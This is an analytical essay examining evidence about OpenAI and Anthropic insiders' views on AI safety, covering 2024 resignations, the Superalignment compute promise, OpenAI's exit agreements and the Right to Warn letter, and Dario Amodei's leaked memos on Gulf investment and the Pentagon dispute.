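Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, gave the best-known reason for leaving. He and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. On May 14, 2024, immediately after Sutskever announced he was leaving, Leike posted "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). Three days later he said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. This is a direct claim about the company's priorities from someone who had dealt with its leaders over resources.

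According to Goldman (2024), Leike ended by telling OpenAI's employees to "Learn to feel the AGI" and to act with suitable gravity, and he said he was counting on them to change the culture. He didn't ask anyone to stop, and he would hardly have encouraged his colleagues to stay and do the work better if he had thought the whole project should end.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had left in April. He said he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", which expresses doubt about both the leaders' trustworthiness and their ability to handle AGI adequately. He also refused to sign the company's exit agreement even though he expected to lose his equity, which is evidence that he meant what he said.

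William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, left earlier in the year. In a podcast interview that summer, he said he hadn't wanted to end up working for the Titanic of AI. The comparison is about the builders' carelessness, since people don't take the Titanic's sinking as a reason to stop building ships.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024. In his farewell essay he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and nor was the world. Newspapers quoted that sentence widely, but he also wrote that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find it controversial. He said he was leaving because he wanted more time for his own research, more freedom to publish, and independence from the company he was writing about. Much like Christiano, he believed the whole industry was inadequately prepared, but he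 didn't present his resignation as a protest.

Rosie Campbell left at the end of the year, after OpenAI closed Brundage's team, where she worked. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified at the Musk trial that team members could look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none where she could do the work she cared about. She said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work". Her reason concerned safety, but she might have stayed if her job had still existed, so her departure is weaker evidence than a resignation from a secure post.

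When Sutskever announced his departure, he did not cite safety as a reason. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally. Few readers took this at face value, because six months earlier he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. He also owned OpenAI shares worth billions of dollars, which gave him a financial reason to keep his farewell friendly. His departure adds little to the evidence in his memo. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the Superalignment team who said that Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, so he had in effect left in November 2023.

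OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, another Superalignment researcher, in April, reportedly for leaking information. He says the alleged leak was the document he had shared for feedback, and that the earlier warning was for sending his security memo to the board. A company spokeswoman later said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. If his account is correct, the dismissal is evidence that OpenAI's managers disliked criticism of its security, but if the company's is correct, it shows only that they enforced a confidentiality rule. Because he didn't choose to leave, his departure is not evidence of his own beliefs, though his later statements are.

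Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described those who left as "individually giving up". Even if each person decided individually, their departures aren't fully independent evidence, because they had all lived through the same events, including the November crisis and the loss of Sutskever as their defender. The number alone also can't show how many left for Leike's reasons and how many for a better job.

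### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest of these claims to check, because it can be compared with a written promise. Research on large AI models requires many specialised chips, and a team without them is mostly limited to studying small models. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which Leike and Sutskever wrote. Leike posted at the time that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

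Kahn reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never kept the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him it received far less through the ordinary quarterly budget. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, the company's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after Altman's return, while one said it had existed from the start.

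The wording of the promise makes the accusation harder to prove than the headline suggests. Let *C* be all the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It promised 0.2 × *C* in total, spread over 48 months, and it closed the team after about ten of them. At a steady rate the researchers would by then have received

0.2 × *C* × (10 / 48) ≈ 0.04 × *C*

or about 4% of *C*. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect a steady rate. The company could have meant 1% or 2% over the first three years and the rest in the fourth. So the fact that the team had not received anything close to 20% by May 2024 doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had broken its word.

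OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team was also smaller than many people thought, because it was 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI hypothetically had ten times as much computing power by 2027, the whole commitment would equal only 2% of the new total.

The refusals are better evidence than the shortfall, because a company that planned to deliver most of the computing power later could still have met modest requests early on, particularly from a team with a four-year deadline. But Kahn's report doesn't compare the team with others at OpenAI. Chips were scarce, and if managers were refusing everyone's requests, the refusals are much weaker evidence of how they ranked safety.

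Kahn's sources also had an interest, since people close to a research team nearly always think it deserves more resources. They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares. According to TheZvi's summary of an interview, Aschenbrenner later said under his own name that OpenAI had broken the commitment, which had helped persuade many people to join. His account is useful evidence of how recruits understood the promise, but he may have been one of Kahn's six sources, so he may not be a seventh.

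OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a post and wrote that they needed to keep raising their safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They did not mention the 20% commitment there. That summer five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked in a letter published by his office whether OpenAI would honour the commitment and, if so, what steps it was taking. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company still upheld it and that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman posted much the same on August 1, NDTV reported.

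OpenAI's original announcement partly supports Kwon. The company called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected "many teams to contribute", so it did not promise the whole 20% to Superalignment. It did, however, promise the 20% to aligning superintelligence, which it described as separate from its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Kwon and Altman widened the purpose to safety in general. Under their version, OpenAI could count the computing power it uses to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, which it would need anyway to sell the product.

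Kwon's answer also kept the 20% figure but replaced the original four years with an unspecified number. The original period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise, but to check, outsiders would need to know both *C* and what the company had counted towards it. For now the evidence supports a narrower charge than Kahn's headline. OpenAI used the 20% figure to recruit people, never told them when they would get the computing power, and later loosened the figure's meaning. Leaders who put this research first would probably have set a schedule, so the episode is evidence against their holding the priority belief. It does not suggest that they thought superintelligence was harmless, because a company can believe in a danger and still give the chips to the product whose revenue pays for them.

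### The closing of two teams

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in the week its leaders resigned and moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work. In October it closed the AGI readiness team, which had studied how the company and the wider world should prepare for AGI. Campbell's team had been particularly worried that a few companies would come to control most of the world's AI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that she said at the trial that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she arrived in 2021 but had turned towards products before she left.

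Campbell testified that about half her team left OpenAI rather than take another job there. This is weak evidence that they disapproved of the company, because people often leave when an employer abolishes their jobs, and half of a small team may be only a few people. The decision to close the team is more informative, because it was the leaders' own choice about what to fund. They could have replaced Brundage and kept the team going.

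Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave the company's side at the trial. He said that about 200 people worked on safety (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026) and listed teams for guardrails and testing, preparedness against severe risks, alignment, and the rules that models should follow. He also said that other teams were doing some of the two closed teams' research.

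Kolter's figure of 200 and Kokotajlo's figure of 16 are compatible because they count different groups. Kokotajlo was counting people who worked on the long-term safety of AGI in 2024, while Kolter was counting everyone in safety in 2026, including those who stop current products from misbehaving. Kolter's figure refutes the idea that OpenAI had abandoned safety work, but it doesn't show whether the company had replaced the work that Leike and Campbell missed. By saying "some", Kolter conceded that part of that work had stopped or was unaccounted for. Two hundred people would be only about 4% of OpenAI's 4,500 staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety across the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

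Kolter oversees these teams, so he has reason to describe them favourably. He was also close enough to OpenAI's founders to attend their launch party in 2015 (Fortune, 2025). But he gave the number in sworn testimony, and the company's opponents could check it, so it would have been foolish to invent it.

His list may already be out of date. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The *Financial Times* then reported that the company had also disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

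### Where they went

Two weeks after he resigned, Leike joined Anthropic, which Amodei's group had founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. In June 2024 Sutskever announced his own company, Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build superintelligent AI without first selling other products, so that commercial pressure doesn't distort the work. Within a year investors valued it at $30 billion. All of them left OpenAI to build, or help build, the same kind of technology elsewhere.

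A person who thought that nobody should build such AI would be very unlikely to join or found a company that builds it, so these choices are strong evidence against explaining the departures that way. The people who made them may still have believed strongly that such AI is dangerous, since Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both give that danger as their reason for existing. The choices mainly suggest doubt about OpenAI, either about its leaders or about whether safety could compete with products there.

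Leike's move to Anthropic doesn't show that he thought its safety work was good enough. Researchers who wanted to study the alignment of the most advanced models had to work at one of the few companies that had them in 2024, and he may have thought Anthropic was only the best of several poor options. Anthropic could also pay him well, so he gave up much less money by changing employers than he would have by leaving the field.

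Kokotajlo and Brundage left the industry. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, and Brundage started one that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Giving up industry pay is a better sign of conviction than moving to a competitor, and it removed a financial reason to play down the risks. Both men now have a professional interest in the public taking those risks seriously, but they acquired it after resigning, so it can't easily explain why they left.

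Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on companies likely to profit from the growth of AI. OpenAI had dismissed him, so he wasn't choosing finance over his old job. His fund shows that he expects AI to become enormously powerful, but it doesn't show whether he fears it.

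## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

From 2019 until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to choose between promising never to criticise it and risking the loss of equity they had already earned. Few outsiders knew this, because the exit agreement also forbade signers to reveal that it existed. Unlike resignations, which show what individual employees thought, the agreements show how much OpenAI's managers wanted to avoid criticism from people who knew the company well.

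### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, as units that entitled them to a share of future profits. People who work for technology companies generally assume that nobody can take back vested equity, any more than an employer could reclaim last year's salary. Vox, which obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI's documents, showed that this was not so there. The process went as follows:

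1. OpenAI sent the leaver a letter stating that anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units".
2. It then supplied the agreement. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. According to Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI: Fallout*, this one also contained a lifetime ban on criticising OpenAI, a non-interference clause and a ban on revealing the agreement itself.
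3. In at least two cases, OpenAI allowed seven days for signing instead of 60. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
4. If the leaver still refused, OpenAI could cancel the units. The incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity gave it this power.
5. One former employee hired a lawyer and held out. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and wrote that he would not be eligible for future tender offers, which would have left him little chance of turning the units into cash.

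Employers commonly pay departing staff something extra for their silence, but OpenAI offered most leavers only what they already owned. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case was closer to the common practice. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, TheZvi, OpenAI dismissed him shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million would have vested and offered to let him have it if he signed, but he refused.

### The signed documents and what Altman said he knew

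After resigning in April 2024, Kokotajlo said publicly that he had given up his equity so he could leave without signing the exit agreement. On May 17, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement and its secrecy clause. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

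Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" but that OpenAI had never used it, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

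Vox published the documents on May 22. Kwon and the head of personnel, Diane Yoon, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that silenced departing employees. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on April 10, 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his.

These signatures are more damaging to Kwon than to Altman. Kwon signed a letter that stated the threat in one plain sentence, while Altman signed long legal documents, which chief executives often sign on their lawyers' advice without reading every clause. But lawyers don't usually add a power to cancel earned pay without mentioning it, and two of Altman's senior colleagues had signed a letter that threatened departing employees with losing their units. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, OpenAI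 did not answer directly. Altman's signature makes his denial less believable but doesn't prove that he lied.

OpenAI's claim that it was already fixing the problem is also doubtful. Kwon's message implies that his team noticed the problem in April, while Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI said it was discovered in February. Either way, the company was slow to act, because Lightcap signed papers with the same terms as late as April 29.

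The leaders' explanations damaged at least one employee's trust in them. TheZvi quotes a CNBC report about an employee who resigned around the start of June. After hearing the leaders' responses, the employee wrote on an internal message board that "my trust in them has been completely broken".

### How OpenAI released former staff

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also said it would remove the ban on criticism from its exit papers and release those who had signed one, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Piper said that these mutual agreements included Sutskever's and probably those of Anthropic's leaders. If she is right, a contract may help explain Sutskever's friendly farewell and Amodei's mild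 2022 account of why he left.

The release was less clear than the announcement. OpenAI told some people that it "is releasing" them and others only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, a former employee who founded METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that changing her agreement required a written document signed by both sides, so she wasn't sure whether an email was enough. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, noticed that he could now criticise the company but still couldn't mention the agreement. He had to ask permission to say that OpenAI had released him. Even so, Piper was confident that the release was broad, because about half a dozen former employees she knew had received it.

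OpenAI kept its control over who could sell equity and how much. CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI said it expected former staff to keep selling at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this was not a promise to ignore what they say. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) profiled a former researcher who held $700,000 of OpenAI equity in July 2026 and considered it overvalued. He was willing to say so in public, so the fear of retaliation may have eased, though he still felt stuck with the equity.

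### Kokotajlo's refusal as a statement against interest

A user of the online forum LessWrong, simeon_c, suggested that funders reward Kokotajlo for refusing to sign. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity he gave up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed, when asked, that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up. If the equity was worth about $2 million, a commonly cited figure, the family would have had roughly $350,000 left.

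In the end he kept his vested units, because OpenAI's promise not to cancel them also applied to him. This hardly weakens the evidence, because he expected to lose the equity when he refused. He said that OpenAI's paperwork and messages had made it clear he would lose it after 60 days. He might have hoped that a court would stop the company, as some people on the forum predicted, but suing OpenAI would have been expensive and risky.

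Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 5% of leavers who have seriously lost confidence in OpenAI would refuse to sign at that price, and that only 0.05% of other leavers would. The likelihood ratio of a refusal is then 0.05 / 0.0005 = 100, which is very strong evidence of lost confidence. The ratio for signing is 0.95 / 0.9995, or about 0.95, which is almost no evidence either way. Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore strong evidence about his own view, but we can't infer that colleagues who signed were satisfied with OpenAI.

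His refusal is also evidence of a narrower belief than people sometimes attribute to him. He told the company he thought the policy was unethical, and he wrote on the forum that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. In June he said that he had expected OpenAI to invest much more in safety research as its models improved, and that it never did. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by TheZvi, he had told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman had seemed to agree, but that little changed. These are complaints about OpenAI's priorities and inadequate safety work, and his willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he meant them.

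The refusal later made him well known, but he could hardly have counted on that in April, and he told the forum that he was "a bit scared of media attention".

### What the Right to Warn signers asserted

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

| Company | Current staff | Former staff | Anonymous signers |
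|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, as did two former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of any company to give his name. The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

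1. not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits
2. to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
3. to let current and former staff raise concerns with the public as well, so long as they protect trade secrets
4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

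The letter contains little new information about the dangers of AI. The signers listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, but noted that AI companies and governments had already acknowledged these risks. They gave no probabilities, described no incidents, and were "hopeful" that the risks could be managed.

The signers were much more specific about secrecy. They wrote that the companies held important information about how capable their models were and how well their safeguards worked, but had only weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with the public. They also wrote that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking out, and that whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts, although many of the risks were not yet regulated. Later laws have begun to fill that gap. The signers had personal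 experience of these agreements, and by June anyone could check part of what they wrote against the documents in Vox.

The letter is good evidence that some insiders thought AI companies hid too much, but weak evidence that they knew of a particular hidden danger. Nanda said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he believed AGI could threaten humanity's existence, and that any company trying to build it had to earn the public's trust.

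The four signers were a tiny share of OpenAI's staff, which had numbered about 770 in November 2023. But employees could only lose by signing the June letter, whereas nearly all the pressure in November had been to sign that month's letter. The four signatures therefore don't show how many colleagues agreed.

Some colleagues who worried about AI disagreed with the letter. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported some protection for whistleblowers but called the fourth request "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff publish confidential information whenever they judged it right, so product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. He also said that AI companies had always let their staff discuss catastrophe in public. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing she might object. Mowshowitz thought the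 fourth request went too far, but doubted that OpenAI's staff were as free to speak as Achiam claimed.

### The complaint to the regulator and the letters from Congress

That summer, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed this with a letter to its chairman on July 1, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company’s non-disclosure agreements with employees* (2024). His firm listed four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

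- OpenAI banned criticism without making an exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell current and former staff about their rights. The complaint contains a lawyer's allegations, and his clients might have gained from a large fine, because the SEC pays whistleblowers a share of some penalties. It also gives almost no evidence that they feared AI. Kohn said it was "not about halting or destroying the development of AI", and an employee who thought AI was harmless could have filed it.

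In their July 22 letter about the 20% commitment, Schatz and four other senators also asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent bans on criticism, according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower claims*. Kwon replied on July 31 that OpenAI would not enforce them, except in specific cases, NDTV reported. The next day Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, asked how many employees had sought the company's permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and how often it had agreed. The answer would have helped to show whether the consent rule had stopped anyone from doing so.

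An OpenAI spokesperson said in response to Grassley's letter that the company had voided the bans "for all current and former employees" in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). This was broader than OpenAI's May announcement, which made an exception for mutual agreements. OpenAI may have extended the release in a second message to staff in July. In a letter dated August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked to see both messages (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024).

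Warren and Trahan also wrote that the open letter's signers had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but the signers did not write that. Kokotajlo, speaking for himself, had given a very similar reason for resigning, so Warren and Trahan attributed his view to all thirteen signers, one of whom had explicitly declined to single out OpenAI.

### Twelve former employees and Musk's lawsuit

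In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, an argument from people who are not parties to a case. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they accused OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit mission that had drawn them to it. Four of them (Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) had also signed the Right to Warn letter by name, so the two documents are not independent. Rosie Campbell, another of the twelve, had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return.

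One of the twelve, Todor Markov, made a separate declaration about the exit agreements. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his knowledge of the agreements and his involvement in them. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things too, and that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. He stated his distrust directly and under his own name. But Goldman reported no new evidence of what Altman had known, so the declaration adds little on that point to the documents Vox had published.

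The twelve were supporting a position that Musk, OpenAI's rival, was arguing in court, and Markov worked for Anthropic, another rival. He told Goldman that he stood to lose "a lot of money" if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. That is a good answer to the suspicion that he was helping Musk for gain. It doesn't fully answer the objection about Anthropic, whose staff might benefit if a court hampered OpenAI, and it doesn't cover the other eleven's finances.

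OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusation against Altman. It said that its nonprofit would remain and that its planned structure was the same as that of Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. This is a fair point about the structure, but it has no bearing on whether Altman told employees the truth.

### Fear of criticism or common practice

OpenAI may have silenced departing employees because it feared what they would say, or because its lawyers used terms that are common in the industry. Common practice explains part of what it did. Bloomberg reported that nondisclosure agreements are standard at many technology companies. Someone who drafts employment contracts told Mowshowitz that anyone who receives equity should expect to sign a ban on criticism, and that it would be surprising if Anthropic didn't use one. If so, a company with nothing to hide would be nearly as likely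 to use such a ban, and the ban alone is very weak evidence that OpenAI feared what former employees would say.

The terms that went beyond common practice are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted. The same person said that a seven-day deadline was highly unusual and unacceptable, and thought it unfair to present a lifetime ban on criticism as a release of claims. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". When a former employee challenged that threat, OpenAI made a new one. It would have had little reason to do so if it had merely copied a standard contract, so somebody at OpenAI probably cared a good deal about keeping former employees quiet.

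OpenAI's exit agreement mainly protected the company from former employees' opinions of its leaders, priorities and safety work. It is unlikely that the agreement was meant to hide a belief that AI is dangerous, because OpenAI advertised that belief. On a recruitment page for its Superalignment team, it warned that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction". The confidentiality agreements that staff signed on joining already covered alarming discoveries, so, as Barnes observed, a ban on criticism has an additional effect only where the critic relies on public information.

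Some of what staff said after the release fits this explanation. As Grassley noted in his letter, several employees told the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that OpenAI had "squeezed" its safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a May launch date. That is evidence that they thought the testing was inadequate and that leaders cared too much about the launch date. But their confidentiality agreements remained in force, so the lack of more alarming disclosures doesn't show that they had nothing more to disclose.

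OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled anyone's equity doesn't settle the matter either. Managers might never have intended to carry out the threat, or it might have worked so well that they never had to. Barnes said that fear of losing money never affected her decisions, but Vox found that most departing employees gave in to the pressure. The best evidence of OpenAI's motive would be what its managers told their lawyers when drawing up the terms in 2019, but such conversations are usually privileged, so courts rarely order companies to disclose them.

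## Leaked memos from Anthropic's chief executive

The best-known private documents from Anthropic are messages that Dario Amodei wrote to his staff. He leads the company through essays, long Slack posts and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). In March 2026, Heath (2026) could find only two of his messages that had leaked, one about investors in the Middle East and one about the Pentagon. A third memo, from 2022, became public through court records.

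### The July 2025 message on Gulf investment

In July 2025 *Wired* obtained a Slack message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted this would enrich "dictators" and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* concluded that Anthropic's leaders were now "singing a dramatically different tune".

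The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with Amodei's earlier public argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The two don't directly contradict each other, because an investor can profit without setting terms. But the profits strengthen an authoritarian government, and a company that expects to need more money may find it hard to refuse that government a favour. Amodei didn't soften his public position afterwards. His February 2026 *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* refers to the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat "autocratic adversaries". He may not count the Gulf states as adversaries, since they are American partners, but he had told his staff that dictators would profit.

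He justified taking the money by the need to stay at the frontier, that is, among the companies with the most capable models. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Gulf investment would enrich dictators, which is bad.
2. No business can refuse every deal from which a bad person benefits.
3. Without the money, Anthropic might fall behind its competitors.
4. It would be worse for the world if Anthropic fell behind than if some dictators became richer.

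The conclusion depends on the comparison in step 4, which someone who cared only about Anthropic's profits would not need. Many people at Anthropic seem to take this comparison for granted. A former employee told the *Post* that colleagues saw themselves as "the responsible ones", and so thought it was responsible for them to acquire more power.

Amodei could have written the message because he sincerely thinks AI is dangerous and wants a careful company in the lead, or because he puts competition first and has learned to describe that as safety. His admission of the downside hardly helps to decide between these explanations, because his readers would have noticed if he had ignored the conflict. Anthropic screened recruits, even for back-office jobs, with a "culture interview", so he was writing to people who had joined for the mission. Both explanations may be partly true, since someone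 can fear AI and still give way to competitive pressure whenever it conflicts with a principle.

A conflict between staying at the frontier and acting safely would distinguish the two explanations. If competing is only a means to safety, Amodei should be willing to fall behind when keeping up would be reckless, and to refuse investors who want influence over the technology. If competition comes first, he should find a reason to go ahead each time. Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude in 2022 counts in his favour, though the account is his own. On the day of Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, he promised to pace the training and deployment of AI, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that it was safe. Keeping that promise while a rival pulled ahead would be much better evidence than the promise itself.

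### The February 2026 memo on the Pentagon

Anthropic did turn down a powerful customer seven months after the Gulf message. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would either compel it to provide its services or designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

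Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The Decoder reports that within hours Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees. The technology news site The Information published it on March 4, according to its programme page *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026).

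In the memo, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about the dispute "just straight up lies". He thought the government disliked Anthropic partly because "we haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)", a line quoted in Peers's *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*. His other reasons were that Anthropic supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits "with integrity". He described OpenAI as wanting to placate its employees while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*. He called OpenAI's staff "gullible" and some of its supporters "Twitter morons".

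On March 5, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the tone of the leaked post. He wrote that Anthropic had not leaked it. He also called it out of date and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", but he did not withdraw any particular claim.

### What he told the public and what he told his staff

On the two restrictions, Amodei's private and public positions match. In his public refusal, he wrote that some uses of AI were outside what current technology could "safely and reliably do". In private emails, he told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with him, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. This is a limited form of the adequacy belief, since it concerns one product in one use. But it was a statement against interest, because companies rarely tell a large customer that their product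 isn't good enough.

The refusal is also evidence for the priority belief. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and Hegseth had warned that he would cut the company off from other agencies and from the department's partners, so Amodei knew roughly what he was risking. The refusal also won public sympathy, and admirers wrote encouragement in chalk outside Anthropic's offices, but Amodei could not have counted on that to make up for the loss. The dispute still isn't the full test that the Gulf message calls for, because refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic money but didn't require it to train its next model more slowly.

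Amodei's public and private statements differed most on trust. In his February 26 statement, he described the dispute as a disagreement over two narrow uses, and after the leak he wrote that Anthropic had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences. He told his staff that the government was punishing disloyalty and that a competitor was lying to help it. He already distrusted Altman, since by his own account he had left OpenAI over its leaders' honesty, but he expressed that distrust more harshly in the memo.

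Later events partly support what Amodei wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that OpenAI acknowledged its agreement had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further limits on intelligence agencies' use of its models. That suggests the original safeguards were weak, but not that Altman had lied about them. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views. Amodei had made a similar accusation, but put more emphasis on flattery of the president.

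Outsiders can learn very little from the apology about which version he believes. Anthropic still hoped to keep supplying the military, so he would have apologised whether or not he stood by the memo. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* treated the statement as made under duress and mocked him for using the administration's preferred name for the department. On the other hand, people write things in anger that they wouldn't defend a week later. His distrust of Altman is probably a settled view, because he has expressed it on other occasions. The line about "Twitter morons" may reflect only his mood that day.

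### How others read the memo

Nolan reported that several people who had sided with Anthropic against the Pentagon complained that many of the OpenAI employees Amodei insulted in the memo had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's two restrictions. Fortune (2026) called Amodei's disdain for Altman "not particularly reassuring" and listed the rivalry between the companies' leaders among the problems for AI safety. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Nolan took to be a veiled reply.

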